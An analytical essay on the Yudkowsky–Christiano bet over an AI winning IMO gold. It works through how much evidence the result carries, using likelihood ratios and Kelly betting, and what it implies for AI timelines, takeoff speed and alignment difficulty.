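Neither company's model solved the "hardest problem" in 2025, however. This was Problem 6 under the default rule, which applied because the problem was combinatorics. OpenAI's model produced no solution, and Wei said it "knew" it did not have a correct one. No AI met Christiano's terms for the hardest problem in any of the four contests, but Yudkowsky had never given a figure for that event, so Christiano had no bet to win. The 2025 exam also had an unusually clear gap in difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder.

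In 2021, Yudkowsky refused to accept the Grand Challenge's condition that developers release the AI before the contest, and his win depended on that refusal. Neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's result would have met the condition, because OpenAI did not plan to release a model this good at mathematics for several months, and DeepMind was going to release its model first to a group of trusted testers.

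This also mattered to people who bet on a similar question elsewhere. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records a market with about $1 million in trades. The market would resolve to "yes" only if the Grand Challenge or a separate AI mathematics prize showed that an AI had won. In the last trades listed, "yes" cost a tenth of a cent per dollar of possible payout.

### The next olympiad

In July 2026, AI systems got full marks at the maths olympiad. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported the result for RedNote, the Chinese social media company also called Xiaohongshu. Huawei announced a perfect score for its own system, Celia, the same week. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report published by GMA Network.

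The organisers also had more control over the test than in 2025. They gave the companies the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and set a time limit for submissions. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that its solutions went to the organisers for grading. This addresses some of Tao's concerns, though the public still had to rely on the companies' accounts of much of what happened inside the systems.

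By then, special research models were no longer the only ones attempting olympiad problems. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, tried the 2026 problems on four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He reported that all four scored 42 out of 42.

With a perfect score, the companies solved the hardest problem, whichever one that was, at the first contest after the period Christiano's forecast covered.

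## How much evidence one settled bet carries

Yudkowsky would have won with any probability above Christiano's, but he would deserve much more credit for saying 90% than for saying 9%. The usual measure of the difference is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the outcome under one view divided by its probability under the other.

For the gold medal, this ratio is 0.16/0.08 = 2 in Yudkowsky's favor. If no AI had won gold by 2025, it would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favor.

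Ratios from separate events multiply, so people often use their logarithms, which can be added. The Alignment Forum entry *amount of evidence* explains that base-2 logarithms measure evidence in bits. One bit is a ratio of two to one, and each further bit doubles the ratio. Gold was therefore one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, while no gold would have been 0.13 bits in Christiano's, which Christiano rounded to an eighth.

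Onlookers can update on the result by multiplying their starting odds by the ratio. Someone who trusted both men equally goes from 1:1 to 2:1, or 67% for Yudkowsky and 33% for Christiano. Someone who favored Christiano by four to one still favors him, but by two to one. If no AI had won gold, someone who trusted both equally would have moved only from 50% to 52% for Christiano.

### Weights and stakes

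Christiano called the prize "1 bit of epistemic credit" because he thought of himself and his opponent as forecasters whose influence grows or shrinks with their results.

A mixture of experts here means a weighted average of several people's forecasts. An onlooker who gives equal weight to Yudkowsky's 16% and Christiano's 8% forecasts a 12% chance of gold. Once the result is known, the onlooker multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to one. A gold leaves Yudkowsky with two-thirds of the weight and Christiano with one-third. If they gave 16% and 8% again on another question, the onlooker would now forecast 13.3%.

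Kelly betting means staking the fraction of your wealth that makes it grow fastest over a long series of bets. A gambler who stakes everything on each favorable bet will eventually go bankrupt, while one who always stakes the same small sum misses out on compound growth.

Suppose each man starts with 1,000 points and they bet at a probability of 12%, the average of their own. Under the rule, Yudkowsky stakes about 45 points and Christiano about 333. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with 1,333 points and Christiano with 667, a ratio of two to one. If not, Christiano leads by 1,045 to 955, or about 1.1 to one. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* did a similar calculation in play money, using rounder odds, and got nearly the same answer.

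Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that each Kelly bettor's share of the total wealth changes exactly as Bayes' rule would change the probability that this bettor is right. They also proved that if an onlooker starts with equal weights on two experts and updates them by Bayes' rule, the weighted average of their forecasts never falls more than one bit behind the better expert in total log score, however many questions there are. This makes the weighted average a good default for people who don't know which expert to trust.

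### What the bet promised beforehand

Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so it is a stretch to say that Yudkowsky predicted it. On either view, the most likely result was no medal and a very small gain for Christiano.

Neither man could therefore expect to learn much from the bet. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky had a 16% chance of gaining one bit of evidence and an 84% chance of losing 0.13 bits. His expected gain was about 0.05 bits (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13). If 8% was right, Christiano's expected gain was about 0.04 bits.

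Odds of 20 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favor require about 4.3 bits of evidence. At an average of 0.05 bits per bet, he would need about 87 independent bets of this kind to reach those odds, even if his probabilities were exactly right. He would gain 14 bits from the roughly 14 bets he won and lose nearly ten bits on the other 73. There is also roughly a one in six chance that the evidence would still favor Christiano after all 87 bets.

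The gold medal produced about twenty times as much evidence as Yudkowsky could have expected from the bet, but that was still only one bit.

### What other numbers would have earned

Yudkowsky originally put the chance of a gold at "over 16%" and Christiano at "under 8%". These were bounds, so the likelihood ratio for a gold was at least two, and would have been six if Yudkowsky privately thought 30% and Christiano 5%. But forecasters can't get credit for numbers they kept private, and Christiano soon treated 16% and 8% as exact.

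Yudkowsky gave a gold 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more credit for a gold than he would get from an event to which he had given two in three and Christiano one in three. If either event happened, the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favor would be two. If it did not happen, he would lose about an eighth of a bit on the gold and a full bit on the other event.

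The table compares the actual bet with some alternatives. The last column assumes that Yudkowsky's probability is the right one.

| Yudkowsky and Christiano | Yudkowsky's gain if it happens | Christiano's gain if it does not | Bets needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% and 8% (the actual bet) | 1 bit | 0.13 bits | 87 |
| 16% and 4% | 2 bits | 0.19 bits | 28 |
| 32% and 8% | 2 bits | 0.44 bits | 13 |
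| 67% and 33% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 13 |
| 75% and 25% | 1.6 bits | 1.6 bits | 6 |

The second row uses Christiano's figure from before he looked through past exams. Raising it to 8% reduced the evidence against him by one bit. The last row shows the kind of disagreement Yudkowsky said would be very hard to find.

Yudkowsky would have earned two bits by saying 32%, but that does not mean he should have said it. If he really believed 16%, saying 32% would have turned an expected gain of 0.05 bits into an expected loss of about the same size. This kind of scoring rewards people for stating what they believe. If he believed something like 32%, he earned one bit less by being cautious.

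Another commenter under Christiano's post gave 30% and, when asked why, offered only an intuition that the problem would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, the commenter earned 1.9 bits against Christiano and 0.9 against Yudkowsky. Few people would conclude that the commenter understands AI better than either of them, which is a good reason to be careful about the one bit Yudkowsky earned.

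### The case for a discount

Christiano's post originally said that readers who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold, and Christiano 1.1 times Yudkowsky's if there was none. One commenter thought this was far too strong, since neither man seemed to have put much effort into the question, and suggested factors of more like 1.05 and 1.005. A factor of 1.05 would move an onlooker from 50% to about 51%, while a factor of 2 would move them to about 67%. The commenter also wanted to consider more than whether there was a gold, and would have updated more on one in 2022 than on one in 2025.

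Christiano replied that a mixture of experts or Kelly betting would give his numbers, but he basically agreed that they were unreasonable as a prescription. He moved them to a footnote, where he wrote that it would be reasonable "to just not update much one way or the other".

Christiano's main reason was that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose model of AI is right. His model does not contain a probability for the olympiad. To get one, he had to guess which problems would be easy for a machine, how hard the labs would try and how well the exam problems would suit a machine. Any of these guesses could have been wrong even if his general picture of AI progress was right. Reading past exams led him to double his estimate but did not change his mind about how AI develops.

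To calculate how much this matters, suppose an onlooker thinks there is some chance that the two figures reflect the two models, and that otherwise both models imply the same 12%.

- If that chance is one in two, the onlooker should compare 14% with 10%. The ratio falls to 1.4, and someone who trusted both men equally moves to 58% for Yudkowsky.
- If it is one in four, the comparison is 13% with 11%, the ratio is about 1.2, and the onlooker moves to 54%.
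- To get down to the commenter's 1.05, the chance has to be about 7%.

Gamblers make the same adjustment when they stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to moving your own probability part of the way towards the market's and then staking the full Kelly amount.

Seven percent seems too low here. Yudkowsky's figure came partly from his suspicion that theorem proving was waiting for a key trick, and the two men disagree partly about sudden advances of that kind. But Christiano had no trend to extrapolate, neither man had looked at the problems before giving his first number, and Yudkowsky never did the research he said he would need to go higher. A figure between 54% and 58% seems more reasonable than either 51% or 67%, but it depends on a chance that nobody has a good way of measuring.

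Another reason Christiano gave for discounting the bet is that it is not independent of other evidence about the two men. Some onlookers already trusted Yudkowsky more because he seemed more willing than his opponents to expect leaps like AlphaGo. If they now give him full credit for the olympiad, they may be crediting him twice for the same trait.

In May 2022, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) criticized Yudkowsky for implying that he was a good forecaster without publishing forecasts that anyone could score. In the comments, Christiano, still sceptical, brought up the olympiad bet and said he felt that the result would be "mostly noise", but "not nothing". He would have preferred to find disagreements on more central topics.

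He also thought both men might well be worse off for betting at all. When people settle on a number quickly, they know they have probably missed some good objections. It is also easier for others to bring up your mistake than for you to boast about a win. Someone who offers to bet on almost anything, as Christiano had, also faces adverse selection, because the other side can look for the topic where the offer is weakest. A loss on a topic chosen this way is weaker evidence about the loser's general judgement.

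### Why more bets would help

Christiano wrote in February that updates of this kind are "slow going" and that a bigger portfolio of bets would be better. In the November thread, he had given an example in which he assigned 4% to each of eight events and Yudkowsky assigned 12%. Christiano would gain a factor of two if none of them happened, and Yudkowsky would gain a factor of about 1.5 (1.6 if calculated exactly) if exactly one did. Christiano could therefore gain much more from being right about eight unlikely events than about one.

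More bets also average out luck, such as an easy exam or a hasty guess. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, support for false hypotheses will very probably approach zero as evidence accumulates. This happens only if the hypotheses assign different probabilities to what people observe, so a hundred bets on questions where Yudkowsky and Christiano agree would not help decide between their views.

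A single contest can provide little evidence about which model is better, even when it includes many bets. In *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation*, Beuoy (2026) simulated a game like volleyball in which the first side to 100 points wins. One model correctly gave each side a 50% chance of winning any point, while a rival gave one side 53%. The models made Kelly bets against each other throughout the game, revising their odds as the score changed. Over 10,000 simulated games, the correct model finished with more money only 55% of the time.

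Beuoy then carried each model's winnings over from one game to the next, and compared this running total with two standard ways of averaging forecast errors. The running total was the best guide to the correct model in 50 of 110 pairings after one game, and in 98 after five. Yudkowsky and Christiano could have kept a similar tally by restating their odds before each year's olympiad, but their bet scored only the odds they gave in early 2022.

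A tally of settled bets has to include the odds as well as the wins, because someone who is right to take a bet at long odds will still usually lose it. One commenter on Jotto999's post pointed to a public registry of bets in which Yudkowsky had lost two and won none, but in one of the two he had staked one unit against twenty.

People who discuss a question without betting on it can end up forecasting different events, as Christiano and Yudkowsky did with the Riemann hypothesis. Christiano gave a one in three chance of a computer proof before sustained world growth of 7% a year, while Yudkowsky gave 65% and 40% for a proof before the end of the world.

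On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, the company's AI, had found a proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every step was valid. World economic growth is still far below 7%.

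If Yudkowsky had put 65% on the same event as Christiano, he would have gained almost another bit of evidence in his favor. At 40% he would have gained about a quarter of a bit. Without such a forecast, each side can pick the figure it likes, and they never agreed whether a proof that a mathematician found with an AI would count. Even a bet with agreed terms and stated probabilities would have added less than the full amount, because the two results are not independent. Anyone who in 2021 underestimated AI's future progress in mathematics was likely to lose both bets.

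## What the gold medal said about timelines and takeoff

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano also said in advance how a gold would change his views on AI, apart from any credit it gave Yudkowsky. He said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would also take it as evidence that his error bars were too narrow. Yudkowsky had long said that the future is hard to predict, while Christiano thought people could predict it well enough to be justifiably surprised by a gold.

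These planned updates are about as large as the one on the two men's credibility. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, which is one bit of evidence, and going from 30% to 50% is about 1.2 bits. Combined with his 8% forecast for a gold, the first update implies that he thought a gold had about a 13% chance if TAI was coming by 2040 and about a 6% chance if it was not. Four years without a gold would have lowered his 25% only to just under 24%.

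He listed more things that a gold would not bear on than things that it would. He and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for theorem proving, so a gold would reveal little about the nature of intelligence. It would not test the habit of extrapolating trends, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate, or his claim that progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had worked on theorem proving. Theorem proving also earned little money, so a gold would not show how much companies invest in valuable AI before a takeoff.

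Christiano thought a gold would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a hard takeoff, even though it had little bearing on whether progress is smooth. He reasoned that a gold would suggest takeoff is limited more by "sociological facts and engineering effort" than by the steady growth of machine-learning models. He seems to mean that an ability can be within reach for years before anyone tries hard to get it, and that if many abilities are like that, they could arrive within a short time.

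He added that if an AI won gold in some of the four years but could not solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but by less. That happened, so by his own account the two rises should have been smaller than 15 and 20 points, though he did not say how much smaller.

### What the 2025 problems could reveal

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued in August 2025 that the contest had revealed little about new AI abilities because of an unlucky mix of problems. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates olympiad problems for difficulty. He rated the five problems the AIs solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50, a level that only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000. An olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025 no problem was rated between 25 and 50, so the results showed only that the AIs' ability was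 somewhere in that range.

Earlier systems had already solved difficult olympiad problems. AlphaProof solved one rated 40 for difficulty in 2024, and in May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think system had solved one rated 30 from the USA Mathematical Olympiad. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, tried publicly available models on the 2025 olympiad. The best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved the problem rated 25 when given four attempts, and earned much of the credit on two problems rated 15. For each attempt, it drafted 32 proofs and chose one by judging them against each other in a knockout tournament.

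Epoch AI did consider the models' reliability a real achievement. The models had one submission per problem and wrote five complete proofs without a logical gap, in ordinary language that no program can check.

Epoch AI asked what people learned in July 2025 that they did not know in June, while Christiano's planned update started from February 2022, when the best theorem provers had solved two olympiad problems in total. The Manifold market was at 45% shortly before the contest, so anyone who agreed with the traders had already made much of Christiano's update by then. Epoch AI's argument is therefore more about when people should have updated than about how much.

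### The kind of AI that won

People who were more impressed than Epoch AI mostly pointed to the kind of system that won gold. DeepMind's 2024 entry was a pair of specialised programs, while OpenAI's 2025 entry was a language model that worked without tools. Wei said his team had relied on two general-purpose methods, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, and using more computation when the model is answering. Reinforcement learning had worked best on questions where a program can check the answer, and a program can't easily check a proof several pages long. Wei himself had expected slower progress. When his doctoral adviser had him forecast in 2021 how good AI would be at mathematics in July 2025, he predicted a score of 30% on MATH, a set of much easier competition problems, and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

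Christiano had mainly been watching for a traditional theorem prover to win in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. He wrote on Manifold that he had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard, one-off combinatorics problems. Instead, a language model won gold in 2025, when the cutoff was 35 points. His doubt about combinatorics held up a little longer, because the problem that neither company's model solved in 2025 was of this kind, and AI systems did not get full marks until 2026.

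This makes the gold medal better evidence for early TAI than the one Christiano had imagined. We learn little about when AI will be able to do other work from a program that wins by grinding through geometry and inequalities, and more from a general model that can write a long, correct argument. But the specialised route that Christiano worried about was also good enough for gold by that summer. Epoch AI notes that Harmonic, whose AI writes formal proofs as AlphaProof does, solved the same five problems.

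The case for a hard takeoff got less support. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said that a small team had used an idea few people believed in to do something even fewer thought possible, which fits Christiano's picture of an ability that was achievable once someone tried. However, three companies solved the same five problems at the same contest, and two of them did it by extending language models that the whole industry was spending heavily on. By 2025 the field was crowded, and the leaders reached this result together, as Christiano would expect. Most of the planned rise from 30% to 50% depended on a kind of surprise that did not happen.

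### A jump or a point on a curve

The best AI scores at the olympiad rose steadily by one problem a year, from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 42 in 2026, although the time allowed also fell from three days to four and a half hours. The scores of language models alone rose more abruptly. In the spring of 2025 the leading ones scored under 5% on the American olympiad, and in July two unreleased ones scored 83% on the international one. Yudkowsky's complaint that people can always find a trend line to fit what happened applies to both descriptions.

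Broader measures leave less room for choice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. *METR Time Horizons*, a discussion from early 2026, explains that METR originally estimated that this length doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3 times a year. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, it doubled roughly every three and a half months, or grew about tenfold a year.

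Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. Developers started to train reasoning models at roughly the same time. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, one of four measures was best fitted by a single straight line, which means it showed no acceleration. That measure was based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on working under these limits.

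Progress sped up more than a year before the gold medal, and the medal looks like a continuation of that faster trend. Wei presented the medal in much the same way, as the latest step in a series of benchmarks whose problems take the best humans about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes.

A steeper curve means that milestones arrive sooner, but not more abruptly. For example, going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of work (about 170 hours) requires 7.4 doublings. This takes 52 months if each doubling takes seven months and 26 months if each takes three and a half, but progress is equally steady in both cases. A hard takeoff would require progress to keep speeding up or make a sudden leap.

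Timelines and takeoff are easy to confuse. One commenter under Christiano's post, looking back after the 2025 result, thought people had confused them because Christiano seemed to believe in both late timelines and a smooth takeoff. The two are also not fully independent, because Christiano's slow takeoff is slow in calendar time. If AI makes the same progress in half the time, people have half as long to react, even if that progress is perfectly smooth.

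### A bet against short timelines

Two months after Christiano set out his terms, Matthew Barnett, who had taken part in the November 2021 thread, and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet only about timelines. They were answering a post that put the chance of AI reaching extremely dangerous levels within three to seven years at more than 30%. They listed seven milestones in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022) and bet that no more than one would happen by the deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026, and three to one in their favor for 2030. One person took the first bet, with $500 on each side. Another took the second, staking $1,500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500.

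Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, more than two years before the first deadline. Barnett had not yet strictly lost, but he thought he very probably would. He had also reviewed each milestone and concluded that nearly all were badly chosen.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
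| A training run on $1 billion of hardware, or with 10³⁰ operations | Computing was doubling every six months, which would be enough if it continued |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems are routine |
| Over 80% on competition-level problems in APPS, a coding test | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| IMO gold, by Christiano's criteria | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard it is |
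| A robot that washes and puts away dishes reliably, at close to human speed | Still a sound prediction |
| A self-driving Tesla that makes under one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most people drive much further than this in a lifetime |

The MATH benchmark first changed his mind. He had relied on other people's descriptions of it as a set of hard competition problems, and on a best published score of only 6.9%. When a new model did far better, he downloaded the problems and found that some were simple enough for an ordinary calculation website to solve. The 6.9% had come from a version of GPT-2, already an old and small model, so the low score mainly reflected a lack of effort. A few months earlier, Christiano had similarly overestimated the difficulty of the olympiad before looking at past problems. In both cases, spending an hour or two with the test itself was more useful than having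 a general view about AI.

Barnett shortened his timelines over two years, by different amounts for different milestones. His median date for an AI that does very well in college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median for AI that radically transforms human life moved from about 2070 to 2047. One commenter told him that losing the bet should have moved him all the way to the short timelines he had bet against. Barnett replied that regulation, wars and other setbacks could still delay the transformation for a long time after the software became impressive.

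Barnett had said in 2022, before any of the results, that there was a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. That objection predates his loss, although he would probably have heard fewer complaints about MMLU if he had won. He had also explained that he and Besiroglu chose benchmarks because they were fairly neutral between views of takeoff. Someone who expects a fast takeoff also expects AI to pass these tests and succeed at the olympiad first, even if it has almost no economic effect before the end. Either side could therefore win or lose such a bet without learning much about how abrupt the change will be.

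The bet is more useful for judging Christiano's third planned update, on error bars. An event he gave an 8% chance should happen about one time in twelve, so one such surprise is weak evidence that his error bars were too narrow. Even the pace of AI mathematics as a whole, which he put near his 90th percentile, is within a reasonable range. But Christiano, Barnett, Besiroglu and Wei all underestimated progress. If the only problem were narrow error bars, some forecasters should have been badly surprised by how slow progress was. These forecasts suggest that people should expect faster AI progress on tests like these and also widen their error bars. However, they are a handful of cases that people remember partly because they were surprising, and Barnett's dishwashing robot suggests that the pattern may not extend to physical work.

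### Is AI speeding up its own development?

By late 2026, much more direct evidence was available on the dispute about takeoff. Most arguments for a hard takeoff depend on AI improving AI, so that each generation builds the next one faster. Between August and October, METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing staff to see whether this had started.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) summarises the main qualifications in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered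 more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further in the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

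Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky and Christiano, now works at METR but not on this assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if the pace of progress has doubled. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Improving algorithms takes researchers' work and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, and computing grows no faster than before, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the increase at roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. If the effect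 keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the two conclusions that people drew from this. He updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research completely, because AI was already better at it than he had realised and was improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an "intelligence explosion", in which progress then keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. An explosion requires better AI to supply much more research labor, the extra labor to be useful without a matching increase in computing, and the research to keep producing better AI. He found strong new evidence for the first condition. For the second, doubling the pace without running short of computing rules out the most pessimistic economic models, but a shortage could still come later. Even without an explosion,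 he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, concluded that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times, five months earlier than in the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all forecast that AI researchers will become good enough in 2027 that a company would choose them, working without humans, over the best human team working without AI. The most bullish of the group had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

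The doubling may have a less dramatic explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's index was an acceleration at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once, by a similar amount, the benefits of training reasoning models may simply have reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. That would be a one-off gain with no feedback loop. This explanation fits the industry-wide figure of 1.4 quite well. It fits less well with METR's judgement about how much of the current acceleration comes from AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for that judgement.

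A second piece of evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. Pachocki (2026) published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

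gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the break has a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research arriving at once. Six months of progress at the new rate equals about three and a half years at the old one, so two years of delayed work would account for a little over half of it. The rest would have to come from the larger training runs that gw thinks OpenAI could now carry out. That is plausible, especially since the stalled years also made the old rate look slower than it should have been.

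Loss is also a partial measure. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Broader capability indices do not show the same break. METR researchers were still trying to explain this mismatch in December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

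AI is lagging in some of the skills it would need to take over research completely. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An olympiad proof is hard to check by machine, but experts agree on what makes it correct. They agree much less about whether a research direction is promising.

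All this is better evidence about takeoff than a mathematics medal. It points towards a faster takeoff than Christiano described in 2021, though less firmly than the headline figures suggest. It also supports part of his account. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how long AI would improve itself slowly before it could do so explosively. If METR is right, the slow phase has begun and people have noticed it, but nobody knows yet whether it will last months or years.

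Christiano's test for takeoff speed was whether world output would double in four years before it doubled in one. Growth has stayed ordinary so far, and if the AI Futures Project's dates are right, each ordinary year makes it harder for the four-year doubling to come first. After two years of 3% growth, output would have to grow by about 37% in each of the next two years to double within four. If the economy takes many years to absorb what AI can do, as Barnett expects, Christiano could still be right about takeoff even though he was wrong about the olympiad.

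## Whether winning the bet supports the view that alignment is hard

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano listed what a gold medal would and would not tell him. Alignment difficulty is on neither list. Anyone who wants to count the gold as evidence that alignment is hard needs an argument connecting the two, and the most natural one has four steps:

1. Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal a higher probability than Christiano did.
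2. He did so because of his general model of AI.
3. The same model implies that alignment is very hard.
4. So the gold should make people more confident that alignment is very hard.

### From the medal to the model

Yudkowsky gave the higher probability, but this only shows that he beat one opponent. The result would support his model of AI only if he had done better than people with other models in general, and the commenter who said 30% did better than he did.

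His figure may well have come from his general model. He had hardly looked at the olympiad, so he had little else to go on, and his suspicion that theorem proving was missing a key trick fits his wider belief in sudden advances.

However, Christiano called the bet mostly "a brute test of a particular intuition", and he may simply have misjudged olympiad problems. One commenter under his post wanted to take Yudkowsky's side of the bet, but probably for different reasons from Yudkowsky's. After the result, another commenter wrote that they had "lost track" of which models had produced the disagreement.

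Christiano's model is also not the only alternative to Yudkowsky's. Suppose an onlooker thinks that if Yudkowsky's model is wrong, two alternatives are equally likely to be right: that of Christiano, who said 8%, and that of deep-learning researchers who simply expected fast progress and would have said 24%. Those figures average 16%, the same as Yudkowsky's estimate. For this onlooker, the gold is evidence against Christiano's model but not evidence for Yudkowsky's.

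### From the model to alignment

Yudkowsky's expectation of sudden leaps is connected to his fear of AI. In the 2021 conversation with Christiano and colleagues, he said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be a disaster largely because he was "straight-up expecting AGI to be different" from coal, nuclear weapons or biology. He also said that intelligence would be less scary if evolution had produced human intelligence by steadily adding more of the same brain. Someone who expects AI to leap ahead as humans did will also expect surprises in mathematics, and will doubt that a weak AI's good behaviour is much evidence of how a strong one will behave.

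However, most of his case for difficulty does not depend on leaps. He set it out again in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, which defends the book against a critical review, alignment researcher Max Harms argues that several of the book's main points do not depend on the speed of takeoff. These include the claims that AI minds are alien and hard to understand, that training an AI to be competent gives it goals nobody intended, and that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI's score at the olympiad is not much evidence about any of these claims.

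Christiano attributes Yudkowsky's confidence largely to Yudkowsky's experience of working on alignment. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* gives the example of MIRI's failed attempt to find a precise formula for "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Christiano did not consider this much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. A good forecast about mathematics does not make Yudkowsky's experience with alignment any more informative.

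The gold could support Yudkowsky's model without making hard alignment more likely, even if alignment is more likely to be hard when the model is right. His model combines several claims, and evidence for the combination may support only one of them. Suppose a friend predicts that it will rain tomorrow and that an old bridge will collapse next year. Rain makes it more likely that both predictions are right, but it is no reason to avoid the bridge. The gold is evidence that alignment is hard only if learning that Yudkowsky was right about the kind of progress that produced it would itself be a reason to think alignment harder.

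### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an onlooker thinks Yudkowsky's model is 50% likely to be right, and puts the chance that alignment is hard at 90% if the model is right and 50% if it is wrong. The onlooker then starts with a 70% credence that alignment is hard (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5).

If the gold counts as one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's model, the model becomes 67% likely and the chance that alignment is hard rises to about 77%. The table shows the results for the discounted factors discussed earlier, both the 1.05 that a commenter suggested and the range of 1.2 to 1.4, which seems more reasonable.

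| Likelihood ratio for the gold | Chance that the model is right | Chance that alignment is hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 50% | 70% |
| 1.05 | 51% | 70.5% |
| about 1.2 | 54% | 72% |
| 1.4 | 58% | 73% |
| 2 (one full bit) | 67% | 77% |

With a reasonable discount, this onlooker becomes two or three percentage points more confident that alignment is hard. If no AI had won gold and the onlooker gave that result full weight, the 70% would have fallen to about 69%. These changes are modest, which fits Christiano's remark in the comments on his post that worldviews don't usually get falsified "so much as modestly undermined".

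The result depends as much on how the model bears on alignment as on the bet. In this example, the chance that alignment is hard is 40 points higher if the model is right than if it is wrong, so each extra point of confidence in the model adds 0.4 points to that chance. If the two probabilities were 70% and 60%, even a full bit of evidence for the model would add less than two points. Two sensible people could easily disagree about these inputs by more than the medal changes the answer.

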